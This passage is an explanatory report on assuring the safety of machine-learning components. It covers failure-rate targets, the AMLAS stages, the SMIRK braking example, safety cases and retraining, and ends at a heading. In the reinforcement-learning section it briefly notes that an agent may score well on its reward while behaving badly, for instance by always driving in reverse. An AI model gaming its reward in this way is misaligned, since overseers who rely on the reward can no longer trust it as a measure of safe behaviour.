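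Allocation also shows which functions need more than a learned model. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) allows a landing system to fail to detect the runway on 1 approach in 10,000, but to give a wrong pitch angle on only 1 in a billion. The model performs a small function within this system and does not operate the controls directly, and conventional software limits and monitors its output.

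For step 6, *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) recommends using a statistical bound on the true error rate in the hazard analysis, because the measured rate may be lower than the true one. Engineers should also count failures of the computer that runs the model.

The team then has to keep the requirements connected to their tests. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) describes software that links each requirement to a metric, an acceptance criterion and test results. By default, a requirement with inconclusive evidence does not pass.

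### Is a failure probability misleading?

Some safety specialists object to giving a learned component any failure probability. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that software failures are systematic, so measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible. It adds that this approach does not help engineers find the design problems that cause the failures.

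*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) replies that standards set probability targets for whole safety functions, and that systematic software faults contribute to a function's failure rate even if no one counts them. Learned components are likely to contain such faults, and engineers can estimate how often operating conditions will trigger them. The paper adds that a warning that often fails to sound may still be better than none if the risk is very low. This could apply to Pai's alert, provided pilots don't become less careful because of it.

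The reply to the claim that measurement is infeasible is that the probability describes how often difficult inputs occur, as it does for the cart's detector.

The objection about hidden design problems is stronger. In the glare example, the failure rate is about 5 in 100,000 in clear conditions and 39 per cent in glare, so the average of 4.4 in 10,000 does not describe any actual approach. If the glare occurs at one taxiway every sunny morning, the crews who use it at that time face the higher rate every time. The FAA's rule against averaging risk across the phases of a flight is a sensible precedent for not averaging across conditions.

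Part of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls probabilistic assessment a main challenge, because safety engineers and machine-learning specialists often define the same concepts differently. Pai notes that some literature calls $\varepsilon$ "accuracy" and $\delta$ "confidence". He avoids both words because they could mean something else to people who certify aircraft.

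### Requirements by scenario or by human performance

The team can address the averaging problem by setting separate requirements for difficult conditions. If glare affects one approach in 1,000, a miss rate of 39 per cent in glare and 10 per cent elsewhere would bring the component just within its allowance. This calculation assumes that misses within each approach are independent, so in practice the team should require a lower miss rate or tell crews not to rely on the alert in glare.

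The difficult conditions for the automated braking system in *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) include variations in lighting, weather, and pedestrians' size and clothing. Engineers can reproduce these variations in a simulator.

A team needs to know whether a model's good results in one condition carry over to another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) proposes a statistical test of this for a laser-based object detector. The team could use the same idea to check whether a model that meets a target in dry weather also meets it in rain.

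Testing each condition separately is expensive. With Pai's tolerance, ten conditions need almost 264,000 independent images.

Requirements can also use human vision as the reference. Pai cites *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, in which Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022) derive requirements from image changes that don't affect human performance. For the sign detector, a team could add haze to photographs until people start to miss the signs, then require the model to maintain its recall up to that point. This would expose a model that fails on a slight blur no pilot would notice. It also gives the team a defensible limit on how much haze to test.

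However, matching human vision isn't enough for this alert, which is meant to help when the pilot has missed the sign, possibly because of glare. If the model is only required to work when people can see the sign, the alert may fail when the crew needs it. A human reference also doesn't measure how often difficult conditions occur, so it can't show that the component meets 2 in 10,000. It works best as an addition to the numerical objective and the separate requirements for known difficult conditions.

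### What happens to false alarms

Pai's requirements cover only approaches where a sign is present. He includes false alerts in his fault tree but leaves them out when deriving the requirements, which he acknowledges makes the requirements too optimistic. A model that reported a sign in every image would have perfect recall and meet every requirement in the table.

The number of detections needed to confirm a sign affects both kinds of error. The table below, which is again not from Pai's paper, is based on three assumptions. The model wrongly reports a sign in 5 per cent of images without one, the aircraft taxis for ten minutes (about 500 separate sets of twelve images), and all errors are independent.

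| Detections needed | Highest miss rate that meets the objective | Taxi operations with a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 1 in 11 |
| 6 | 12% | 1 in 180 |
| 7 | 8% | 1 in 4,000 |

Independence is even less realistic here, because a red poster that looks like a sign may stay in view for all twelve images. The team would have to test sequences with such objects, which Pai's assumptions exclude.

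The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the system does in response. In Pai's system, a false alarm distracts the crew, and repeated false alarms could teach them to ignore the system. If the system also braked, a false alarm could injure someone. Gong and Wang (2026) note in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* that false activations of automatic emergency braking can cause unnecessary harsh braking in city buses and make people less willing to accept the braking system.

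Engineers therefore need a separate limit on false alarms, with its own severity rating and allocation. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* limits the share of wrong detections among those the system accepts. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies vision-based landing, counts the model as wrong on an image if it misses an object or reports one that isn't there. It also measures how much a safety monitor reduces the system's availability. Pai plans to extend his method with a multinomial model, which allows more than two outcomes per image.

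A checker can remove some false alarms, but it may also reject real signs. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023), a monitor uses classical computer vision to check the signs an AI model detects against set specifications. If a similar checker in Pai's system wrongly rejected 3 per cent of correct detections, the detection rate would fall from 90 per cent to $0.9 \times 0.97 = 87.3$ per cent. The miss rate would rise to 12.7 per cent, just over the 12.4 per cent limit.

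## Specifying the data and testing the trained model

Pai's requirements limit how often a model may miss a sign, but they don't specify how to build a model that meets them. Developers of handwritten software would next write a more detailed specification. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, note that a learned model typically has representative data sets instead. A requirement that the cart stop for kneeling workers, for example, has no effect on the model until someone photographs kneeling workers for the data sets.

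The choice of photographs is therefore a safety requirement, and developers need to trace it to a hazard and test it like any other. They may want to leave it vague, because a model can learn from examples what nobody has written down. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is a problem for rare events such as accidents. An ordinary collection of images contains few examples of the situations that lead to them.

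Writing a requirement that someone can check is harder than it looks. Arief and colleagues give the example of an image classifier whose input gate must reject any image with a blur score above 0.35. The gate passes the acceptance test if it rejects every image in a blurred set. A gate that rejected all images, sharp or blurred, would pass, so the team also needs to limit how many sharp images the gate may reject.

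### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS starts from the safety requirements of the whole system and follows one learned component through six stages. It mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before release and then stay fixed.

| Stage | What the team must produce | On the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the learned component | Report any person within three metres |
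| 2. Safety requirements | Limits on the model's performance and robustness, with evidence that they are the right limits | A maximum miss rate that holds for every posture and level of light |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification, three separate data sets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results | Images of staff standing, kneeling and crouching |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results | A network and a detection threshold |
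| 5. Verification | Results for every safety requirement, and a log showing that the testers worked independently | Tests on images that the developers have never seen |
| 6. Deployment | Results from testing the model inside the system, and a log of its erroneous behaviour | Trials with dummies in the aisles |

At the end of each stage, the team also writes a short argument explaining why the evidence is good enough. These arguments later form part of the safety case.

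Developers train the model on the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data. When they think a model is ready for release, an independent team tests it on the verification data. The developers must not see these images, because they could add a failed image to the training set and teach the model that one answer without fixing the general weakness. Unlike the developers, the independent team collects images by looking for realistic ways to make the model fail. For the cart, it might photograph a worker kneeling behind plastic film in a dim aisle, a combination that would rarely occur in a normal week.

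Teams often have to return to an earlier stage. A programmer can usually trace a bug to a line of code, but a developer can't tell what to change in a network from an image it gets wrong. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a model does badly in bright sunlight, so the team returns to stage 3 and collects more sunlit images.

### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

AMLAS sorts data requirements under four properties. Hawkins and colleagues use the accuracy limit in this table for boxes around pedestrians. The other figures are invented for the cart.

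| Property | Meaning | A requirement that someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the equipment and surroundings in which the model will work | Every image comes from the cart's own type of camera, mounted 40 to 50 centimetres above the floor |
| Completeness | The data cover the whole operating domain | There are at least 200 images for each of the 120 combinations of posture, light, floor and location |
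| Accuracy | The labels and measurements are right | Every box contains the whole person and is at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would |
| Balance | The mix of examples suits the model's use | Each of the four postures makes up at least 20 per cent of the images of people |

Data from the place where the model will be used may still not be relevant. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) cautions manufacturers against assuming that a hospital's own past records are unbiased, because its equipment, staff, procedures and patients changed while the records accumulated.

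Whether a data set is complete depends on how finely engineers divide the domain. For a model that recognises 43 kinds of road sign, Hawkins and colleagues list seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which gives $43 \times 7 \times 7 \times 8 = 16{,}856$ combinations. A systematic check of these combinations can show that the data lack, for example, a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins's later stop-sign example has the same number of sign classes but divides the conditions differently, which gives 74,304 combinations.

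Poor labels can make good images less useful. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which three specialists labelled the images first by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors with the labels from the discussion than with those from the vote.

Their example of unbalanced data is the training set of a DeepMind model that predicts acute kidney failure, in which 93.6 per cent of the records came from men. Suppose such a model detected 90 per cent of cases in men and 60 per cent in women (invented figures). On test data with the same mix, it would detect $0.936 \times 90 + 0.064 \times 60 \approx 88$ per cent of cases. In a hospital where half the cases are women, it would detect 75 per cent.

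### SMIRK, a complete published example

Few companies publish their safety evidence, so it is hard to see how this works in practice. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied every stage of AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and released the software, the data and all 34 documents. The system runs only in a commercial driving simulator, and they stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

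They kept the operating domain as small as possible. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres an hour on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 kilometres an hour.

A radar detects an object ahead and calculates the time to a collision. If that is under four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few handwritten rules reject implausible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes at full power. At top speed the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in the requirements.

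The team found two hazards. A missed pedestrian is the more severe, but the driver can still brake. Needless braking, which Borg and colleagues call "ghost braking", can also kill, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. From these hazards the team wrote twelve requirements on the component, including six for performance:

- identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 per cent
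- miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres
- produce no more than 0.1 per cent false detections per image within 80 metres
- in 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, miss the pedestrian in at most one image
- place the pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position
- process at least ten images a second

The fourth is much stricter than the first two. If a model missed 7 per cent of images, each independently of the others, only 96 per cent of its five-image sequences would contain at most one miss. To reach 99 per cent, it could miss no more than about 3.3 per cent of images.

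Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent from an example in AMLAS and checked by experiment that it suited their system. A reader can trace five of their data requirements up to that figure but no further, because they didn't derive it from an acceptable rate of deaths. Pai, by contrast, derived his limit from a safety objective.

The team derived twenty data requirements from the twelve model requirements, and a matrix shows which data requirements support which model requirements. To meet the data requirements, the team generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians, using eight characters from the simulator's catalogue in 616 scenarios each. In 560 of the 616, the character crosses the road from either side, at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, the character walks or runs along the road. Another 100 scenarios show plain shapes such as cones and spheres, for which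 the car should not brake.

The images are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies in all three data sets, so the team split them by character. The developers trained the model on three adults and a cylinder and compared candidate models on two other adults, a sphere and a cone. The verification data contain a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. This split is a demanding test of whether the model recognises unfamiliar people, but the training data contain no children, although one data requirement calls for a fair representation of ages. The network that rejects unfamiliar images might therefore reject a child.

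The team wrote precise requirements and published its scenarios, so outsiders can check the scenarios against the requirements. One requirement covers pedestrians "from standing still up to running at 15km/h", and Borg and colleagues note that some detectors are known to have difficulty with stationary pedestrians. Yet the slowest pedestrian in the listed scenarios moves at one metre per second. They acknowledge other gaps, including that the simulator's catalogue has no girls and no female construction workers. One of their main lessons is that using simulated data particularly limits the value of the negative examples, because an object such as a cone moving across a road is a poor substitute for a deer.

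### Reinforcement learning without a data set

In reinforcement learning, the model, usually called an agent, learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The situations it learns from depend on what it does, so there is no fixed set of examples to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

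Its main change is to replace the three data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan that the developers don't see. The four data properties then apply to the simulator and how training uses it. The simulator is accurate if it reproduces real motion, complete if it covers the operating domain, and relevant if its sensor readings match those of the real machine. For balance, the training plan must make the agent explore widely and return to situations where it needs more practice.

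The safety requirements also concern whole sequences of actions, because engineers can seldom judge a single turn of the wheels safe or unsafe on its own. Testers need measures other than the reward, since an agent may score well while behaving badly, for instance by always driving in reverse. An unresolved difficulty is that the reward, which developers design in stage 4, influences which situations the agent visits and so changes the data that the team was supposed to settle in stage 3.

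Imrie and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or lingering in unsafe zones. The independent team ran 500 missions from random starting points and 250 from points close to the obstacle.

| | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
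| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle meets all three requirements on average but fails two of them near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3 to rethink the plans.

Even the average result is weaker than it looks. A score of 60.8 per cent is 304 successes, only four more than the minimum, and such a count typically varies by about eleven through chance alone. The time limit was also meant to apply to each mission, and a vehicle that averages 15.51 time steps could still exceed the limit of 20 on many of them.

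### Testing scenario by scenario

The National Academies committee would build separate results for each scenario into the V-model from the start. On the left arm, designers first divide the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios covering weather, other road users and deliberate attacks. For each scenario and each learned component, they state how much training data they need and how it should vary.

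They can estimate the amount from a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose the cart's detector misses 4 per cent of kneeling workers after training on 10,000 images of them and 2 per cent after 40,000. If each fourfold increase continues to halve the errors, reaching a 1 per cent miss rate takes 160,000 images and reaching 0.1 per cent takes 16 million. At some point it is cheaper to slow the cart down than to collect more images. The committee describes the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design.

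Training normally minimises the average error, which lets a model do badly in rare situations if it gains enough in common ones. The committee therefore wants developers to penalise errors more heavily in scenarios where they could do more harm. It also wants them to engineer the training data so that the model reaches a set accuracy in each scenario. It calls this a fundamental change in how people develop such systems.

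The model must also output a confidence level for each prediction, and developers must calibrate these levels. If the model gives 99 per cent confidence that an aisle is empty on 10,000 occasions, someone should be in the aisle on about 100 of them. Calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data must resemble the inputs the model will receive in service.

On the right arm, a separate team writes its own data requirements and collects its own test data. It measures errors in each scenario and checks for shortcuts like the snow behind the bears, for example by changing the background of an image to see whether the model's answer changes.

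This coverage of scenarios replaces code coverage, because running the model on a single photograph can execute almost all of its code. Hawkins and colleagues require testers to show that their tests cover every relevant dimension of variation and combinations of these dimensions. In the road-sign example, as few as 344 images ($43 \times 8$) could include every pair of conditions at least once, while covering every combination of all the conditions would take 16,856. The smaller test would reveal a failure on one sign in heavy fog, but might miss a failure that occurs only when that sign is in heavy fog at night.

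Some researchers instead measure how many of a network's neurons the tests activate. Hawkins and colleagues say this is not strictly analogous to code coverage, though it can help testers find inputs unlike the training data. A neuron usually has no purpose that a reviewer can compare with a requirement, so activating every neuron would not show that the cart detects kneeling workers.

### What a run without failures proves

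Suppose the cart passes every trial in one scenario. The Hoeffding bound that Pai used would give a limit on the true failure rate, but there is a simpler and tighter rule when nothing has failed. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the $n$ trials are independent, the chance of a perfect run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a perfect run would happen only one time in twenty:

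$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred trials without a miss support a claim that the cart misses at most 1 in 100 kneeling workers. Doing the same for all 120 combinations takes 36,000 trials, or 360,000 if the limit is 1 in 1,000.

The same rule shows why road testing can't settle the safety of a driverless car quickly. In a calculation that the RAND Corporation made well known in 2016, human drivers in the United States have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is at least as safe, a company needs

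$$n \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years. One death along the way would raise the total to about 435 million miles. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would almost certainly fail this test, because it would have three deaths on average in that distance. Even a car twice as safe would get through without a death only 22 per cent of the time.

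Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of September 2025, according to its published safety data. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the upper bound on the death rate would still be 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. The fleet has driven much further since then, and its total may now be near or above 275 million miles.

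Driving that many miles would still leave doubts about safety. A company that updates its software regularly spreads its miles over many versions, and the latest one may have driven relatively few. The figure for human drivers also averages over motorways, country roads, old cars and drunk drivers, so it isn't the right comparison for a fleet that works mostly in cities. Less serious crashes are more common, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles, but a car could be good at avoiding small collisions and still make a rare error that kills.

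### Simulation, proofs and robustness tests

Simulation can reduce the mileage by concentrating on dangerous moments. Suppose a child runs into the road in front of a car once in a million miles. A company would have to drive three billion miles to meet 3,000 such children, but it can simulate 3,000 varied cases in far less time. If the car avoids the child in all of them, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. Such cases would then add at most one collision per billion miles, or 0.1 per 100 million, to the overall rate.

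The company still needs real traffic data to know how often children run into the road, and a simulator that reproduces whatever makes them hard to detect. The simulated cases must also differ, because repeating one case 3,000 times would give a fixed model only one test. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a simulator may need its own approval before anyone relies on it, as some aviation software tools do. The catalogue must also contain the scenario, and simulation cannot ensure that it does.

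Formal verification proves mathematically that a model behaves in a stated way for every input in some region, which no finite test can do. In their *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), US defence test officials recommend formal methods to complement physical testing, because they consider comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many AI components.

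These methods suit small networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. Researchers have proved that a neural-network version of an aircraft collision-avoidance system gives consistent advice across whole regions of its inputs. Proofs about vision models establish much less. A typical one shows that a model's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user can learn little from this about how the model performs in rain. The National Academies committee adds that the methods don't scale to large networks, and that nobody knows how to write "there is a car in this image" as a mathematical property.

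A proof also depends on translating the requirement correctly into a formal property. Imrie and colleagues used a model checker, a program that tests such a property against a simplified mathematical model of a system. The properties they print swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require the vehicle to crash on at least 60 per cent of missions. The reported results show that the team checked the right outcomes, but the slip is easy to miss even in a two-line specification. The team built the simplified model from 5,000 simulated missions, so any flaw in the simulator would carry over into the check.

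Robustness tests are less conclusive but often more useful. A tester can blur an image in small steps until the detector fails, then relate that level of blur to dirt on the lens. This finds weaknesses with little effort and gives the system's engineers a limit they can use to decide, for example, how often to clean the camera. Deliberate attacks remain a serious problem. The National Academies committee reported in 2025 that the best models scored little more than 70 per cent on a standard test with images altered to fool them. Robustness tests also cover only the disturbances testers choose, so a model that copes with blur, glare and noise may still fail when a worker wears a new kind of helmet.

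### Can anyone show that data requirements are complete?

The most serious objection to this work is that nobody can show the list of conditions is complete. The National Academies committee accepts the point. Nobody can collect data for every possible input, so a specification made of data always has gaps. Safety then depends on the model responding sensibly to inputs that fall between its training examples, such as a worker halfway between kneeling and standing. The committee says this is inherently difficult for some learning algorithms.

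One partly convincing answer is that written specifications of the outside world have gaps too. "A standing adult at three metres" left out kneeling workers before anyone trained a model. But a reviewer can read handwritten code to see what it will do in a case the specification omits.

A better reply is to estimate the size of the gap. The committee suggests having several teams write requirements independently and treating close agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. Capture-recapture, a technique biologists use to count animals, can turn such agreement into a number. Borg and colleagues had several reviewers inspect their documents separately, then used the technique to estimate how much work remained.

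Two teams could do the same with scenarios. Suppose one lists 60 for the cart, the other lists 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's scenarios, so if the teams worked independently, its 50 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be about 75. Together they have listed 70, so around five are missing. If only 25 had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 120, with 35 missing, and it would be too early to start training.

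This gives managers a reason to continue or stop, which a bare claim of completeness does not. It fails when both teams share a blind spot, because a scenario that neither would think of doesn't affect the overlap. Two teams of vision specialists might both forget that the forklift contractor could fit blue warning lamps. Including a floor supervisor and a night cleaner in one of the teams would help more than adding another engineer. The cart still needs monitoring after release and protections that don't depend on the training data, such as its low speed and touch-sensitive forks, to deal with whatever everyone misses.

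## Making the safety case, accepting the risk and managing change

By the end of testing, the cart's makers have image counts, trial results and an estimate of how many scenarios they have missed. The person who decides whether the cart may enter the warehouse needs more than this, because whether a miss rate of 1 in 100 is acceptable depends on what happens after a miss. Engineers therefore provide a safety case, which connects the evidence to the original hazard. McDermid and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment.

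### A short safety case for the person detector

The top claim might be that version 4 of the person detector, together with its safeguards, keeps the risk of the cart striking a worker in the picking aisles within the set limit. The context lists the conditions in which the claim holds: dry, level, lit aisles; adults on foot; and a top speed of one metre per second. If somebody raises the speed to two metres per second, the cart cannot stop before hitting a kneeling worker detected a metre and a half away.

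Four sub-claims support the top claim. The figures are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Requirements: the risk stays within its limit if the detector misses at most 1 in 100 people at a metre and a half, in every posture and level of light | Hazard record, stopping-distance calculation and fault tree |
| Data: the images cover all 120 combinations of posture, light, floor and location | Image counts, a check of the labels, and a comparison of two teams' scenario lists |
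| Testing: the released version meets the limit in every combination | 300 independent trials of each combination, without a miss |
| Architecture: the laser scanner stops the cart for at least 95 in 100 of the people the detector misses | Trials in which the scanner stopped the cart for 297 of 300 people whom the detector had missed during development |

The top claim needs all four. Perfect test results are worth little if the requirement is wrong.

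Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with claims at the top and evidence at the bottom. McDermid and colleagues' method for autonomous systems builds this tree over eight phases. At the end of each phase, the team fills in a standard argument with the documents it has just produced. AMLAS supplies the argument about the learned component, and this argument becomes one branch of a case that also covers the brakes and the battery.

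### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, first appeared in 2020, with Philip Koopman as its principal author. It centres the evaluation on the safety case. It doesn't prescribe a sensor, a number of test miles or an acceptable accident rate, so the developer has to choose the claims and defend them.

Instead, the standard lists many topics that a case should address, including unusual road users, maintenance and misuse. Some topics are mandatory, and developers may leave out certain others if they explain why. An independent assessor must examine the case, and the developer must keep checking it in service with safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is probably false and someone must re-examine it.

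The lists should help a team remember people it would otherwise overlook, such as the night cleaner. But they can't strengthen a weak argument, and without fixed thresholds two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same case. SCSC (2022), guidance from a British network of safety engineers, takes a similar approach to autonomous systems. It expects developers to show evidence for each of its objectives or argue that an objective needs only superficial treatment. The guidance acknowledges that the objectives rest more on theory than on practice and are not yet "proven through use".

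### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. The reviewer tries to think of defeaters for each claim in the case.

| Sub-claim | Possible defeater | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Mechanics lie on wheeled boards to repair the racking, and nobody listed that posture | Ask the people who work there at night |
| Data | The labellers skipped anyone more than half hidden | Have someone else label a sample again |
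| Testing | The 95 per cent confidence applies to each combination separately, not to all 120 together | Ask for about 775 trials of each combination instead of 300 |
| Architecture | The 300 missed people came from earlier versions of the model, and version 4 may miss different ones | Test the scanner on version 4's own misses |

The team can disprove a defeater, change the system or narrow the claim. For example, the warehouse could ban repairs while the carts are running, and the team would add the ban to the context. If none of the three options is possible, the doubt should stay in the case, where whoever accepts the risk can read it.

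### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases because engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather they try to show that it is unsafe, as in a hazard analysis.

The best-known example in her favour is the RAF's Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise.

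Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can look for problems the writers would rather not find, and that a written list of defeaters makes doubts harder to hide. Independent review is a weaker safeguard than this suggests, because a reviewer also needs time, access and some reason to object. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had approved work it had not properly examined.

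There is little empirical evidence either way. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found faulty reasoning in real safety arguments (*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, 2006), which shows that reviewers let some of it through. But no controlled study seems to have tested whether teams that write safety cases build safer systems, or whether recording defeaters helps them find more faults. The criticism seems strongest against cases written to justify a finished design. If the team starts the case alongside the hazard analysis, Leveson's search for ways the system is unsafe can supply the defeaters.

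### Who may accept the remaining risk

Suppose a US military depot buys the cart. Under MIL-STD-882E, the level of each remaining risk determines who may accept it.

| Risk | Who may accept it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, who heads acquisition for a military service or agency | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
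| Medium or Low | The manager of the programme | No, but the representative still takes part |

These ranks come from a 2015 policy. DoD (2020) has since replaced the part on systems engineering, so a programme should check the current instruction and its own service's rules. The users' representative must be a peer of the official who accepts the risk, which makes it harder for that official to overrule the people who will work beside the cart.

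A learned model makes it difficult to know which row applies. Take the case in which the vision model mistakes a kneeling worker for a pallet, which leaves only the slow approach and the touch-sensitive forks to protect the worker. Suppose the model makes this mistake in 2 of 300 trials. The cart will meet a kneeling worker in this way about 1,000 times in its life, and the engineers guess that 1 mistake in 10,000 would be fatal. The probability that the cart kills someone during its life is then

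$$1{,}000 \times \frac{2}{300} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0007$$

In the standard's example scale, a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand is "Remote", and a Remote probability of death is a Serious risk. But 2 mistakes in 300 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 0.08 to 2.4 per cent. At the upper end, the probability of a death is 0.0024, which is "Occasional", so the risk is High and a more senior official has to accept it. With ten times as many trials and the same share of mistakes, the upper end would still be just inside High.

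This range covers only chance variation in the trials. It doesn't allow for differences between dummies and real workers, or for an error in the guess of 1 in 10,000. It is sensible to rate the risk at the upper end of the range and show the official both figures. The official should also know how many carts the depot will buy. Even at the lower estimate of 0.0007, three fleets of 500 carts would together cause about one death.

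Risk acceptance applies to a particular configuration in particular operating conditions. The Department of Defense also requires a new decision if accident reports or users' experience show that a risk is higher or lower than people thought.

### Retraining is a design change

A model with new weights is a new design, though developers may describe retraining as routine maintenance, especially when they haven't changed any code.

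Suppose the old vision model makes 1,000 errors on a million test images and the new one makes 800, but 300 of the 800 are on images that the old model got right. The new model has therefore fixed 500 errors, kept 500 and added 300. The team sorts the 300 new errors by the hazard they could cause.

| Error | Old model | Fixed | Kept | Added | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a person in an empty aisle | 700 | 440 | 260 | 90 | 350 |
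| Misses a person while the cart is driving | 250 | 50 | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| Takes a kneeling worker for a pallet | 50 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 300 | 800 |

The new model makes fewer errors overall because it causes half as many needless stops, but errors that could injure someone have risen from 300 to 450.

The team must reopen the hazard of driving forks into a worker, because the relevant mistake is now twice as common and the scanner can't catch it. The hazard of striking someone in an aisle must be reopened too, for two reasons. Misses have increased by 40 per cent, and the new ones may also get past the scanner more often. If the scanner fails on 1 per cent of the old misses, both fail together on 2.5 images in a million. If most of the 150 new misses involve plastic film and the scanner fails on 20 per cent of them, the figure rises to

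$$200 \times 0.01 + 150 \times 0.2 = 32$$

in a million, almost 13 times as many. The joint failures would have increased even if the total number of misses had fallen.

The review of needless stops can be shorter. There are fewer of them, so the supervisor should be less likely to tap "resume" without looking. But if the 90 new ones are all beside a fire exit, the team has to reopen that hazard as well.

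### Checking a change before and after release

Before retraining a model, the team does an impact analysis by tracing from the part it wants to change to every claim and hazard that depends on that part. Since a model has no partitions to contain a change, the team should start from every function that uses the model's output.

The team then runs both versions on a regression set, a fixed collection of inputs with known right answers, and compares the results input by input, because comparing only totals would have hidden the 300 new errors. The set also has to contain enough difficult cases. In a random sample of 10,000 images, the team would expect an average of 0.5 pallet mistakes from the old model and 1 from the new model, so it couldn't reliably detect the doubling. As in the original verification, the independent testers need images that the developers haven't used.

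The team then releases the new model in stages. At first, the model can run in the background while the old one controls the carts, and the team reviews the cases where they disagree. Then a few carts can use the new version. In a warehouse with a million encounters a year, five carts out of fifty have about 1,900 encounters in a week. A model that misses 1 person in 1,000 would miss about two of them, and one with a 50% higher miss rate would miss about three. A week's trial can therefore reveal a gross fault but not an increase of this size. Running the model in the background on all fifty carts covers ten times as many encounters, but it doesn't show how people react to the way the new version drives.

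After release, the team watches for drift, a change in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and right answers. The cart can't record the people it fails to detect, so the team can't count misses directly. It can instead count how often the scanner finds an obstacle where the camera reported nothing. If this normally happens once in 1,000 encounters, the warehouse should have about 19 cases a week. Forty in one week would be unlikely to happen by chance and might mean that the forklift contractor has fitted new lamps. This indicator doesn't work if both sensors miss the same person, so somebody still has to review near misses and reports from staff.

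### Changes approved in advance

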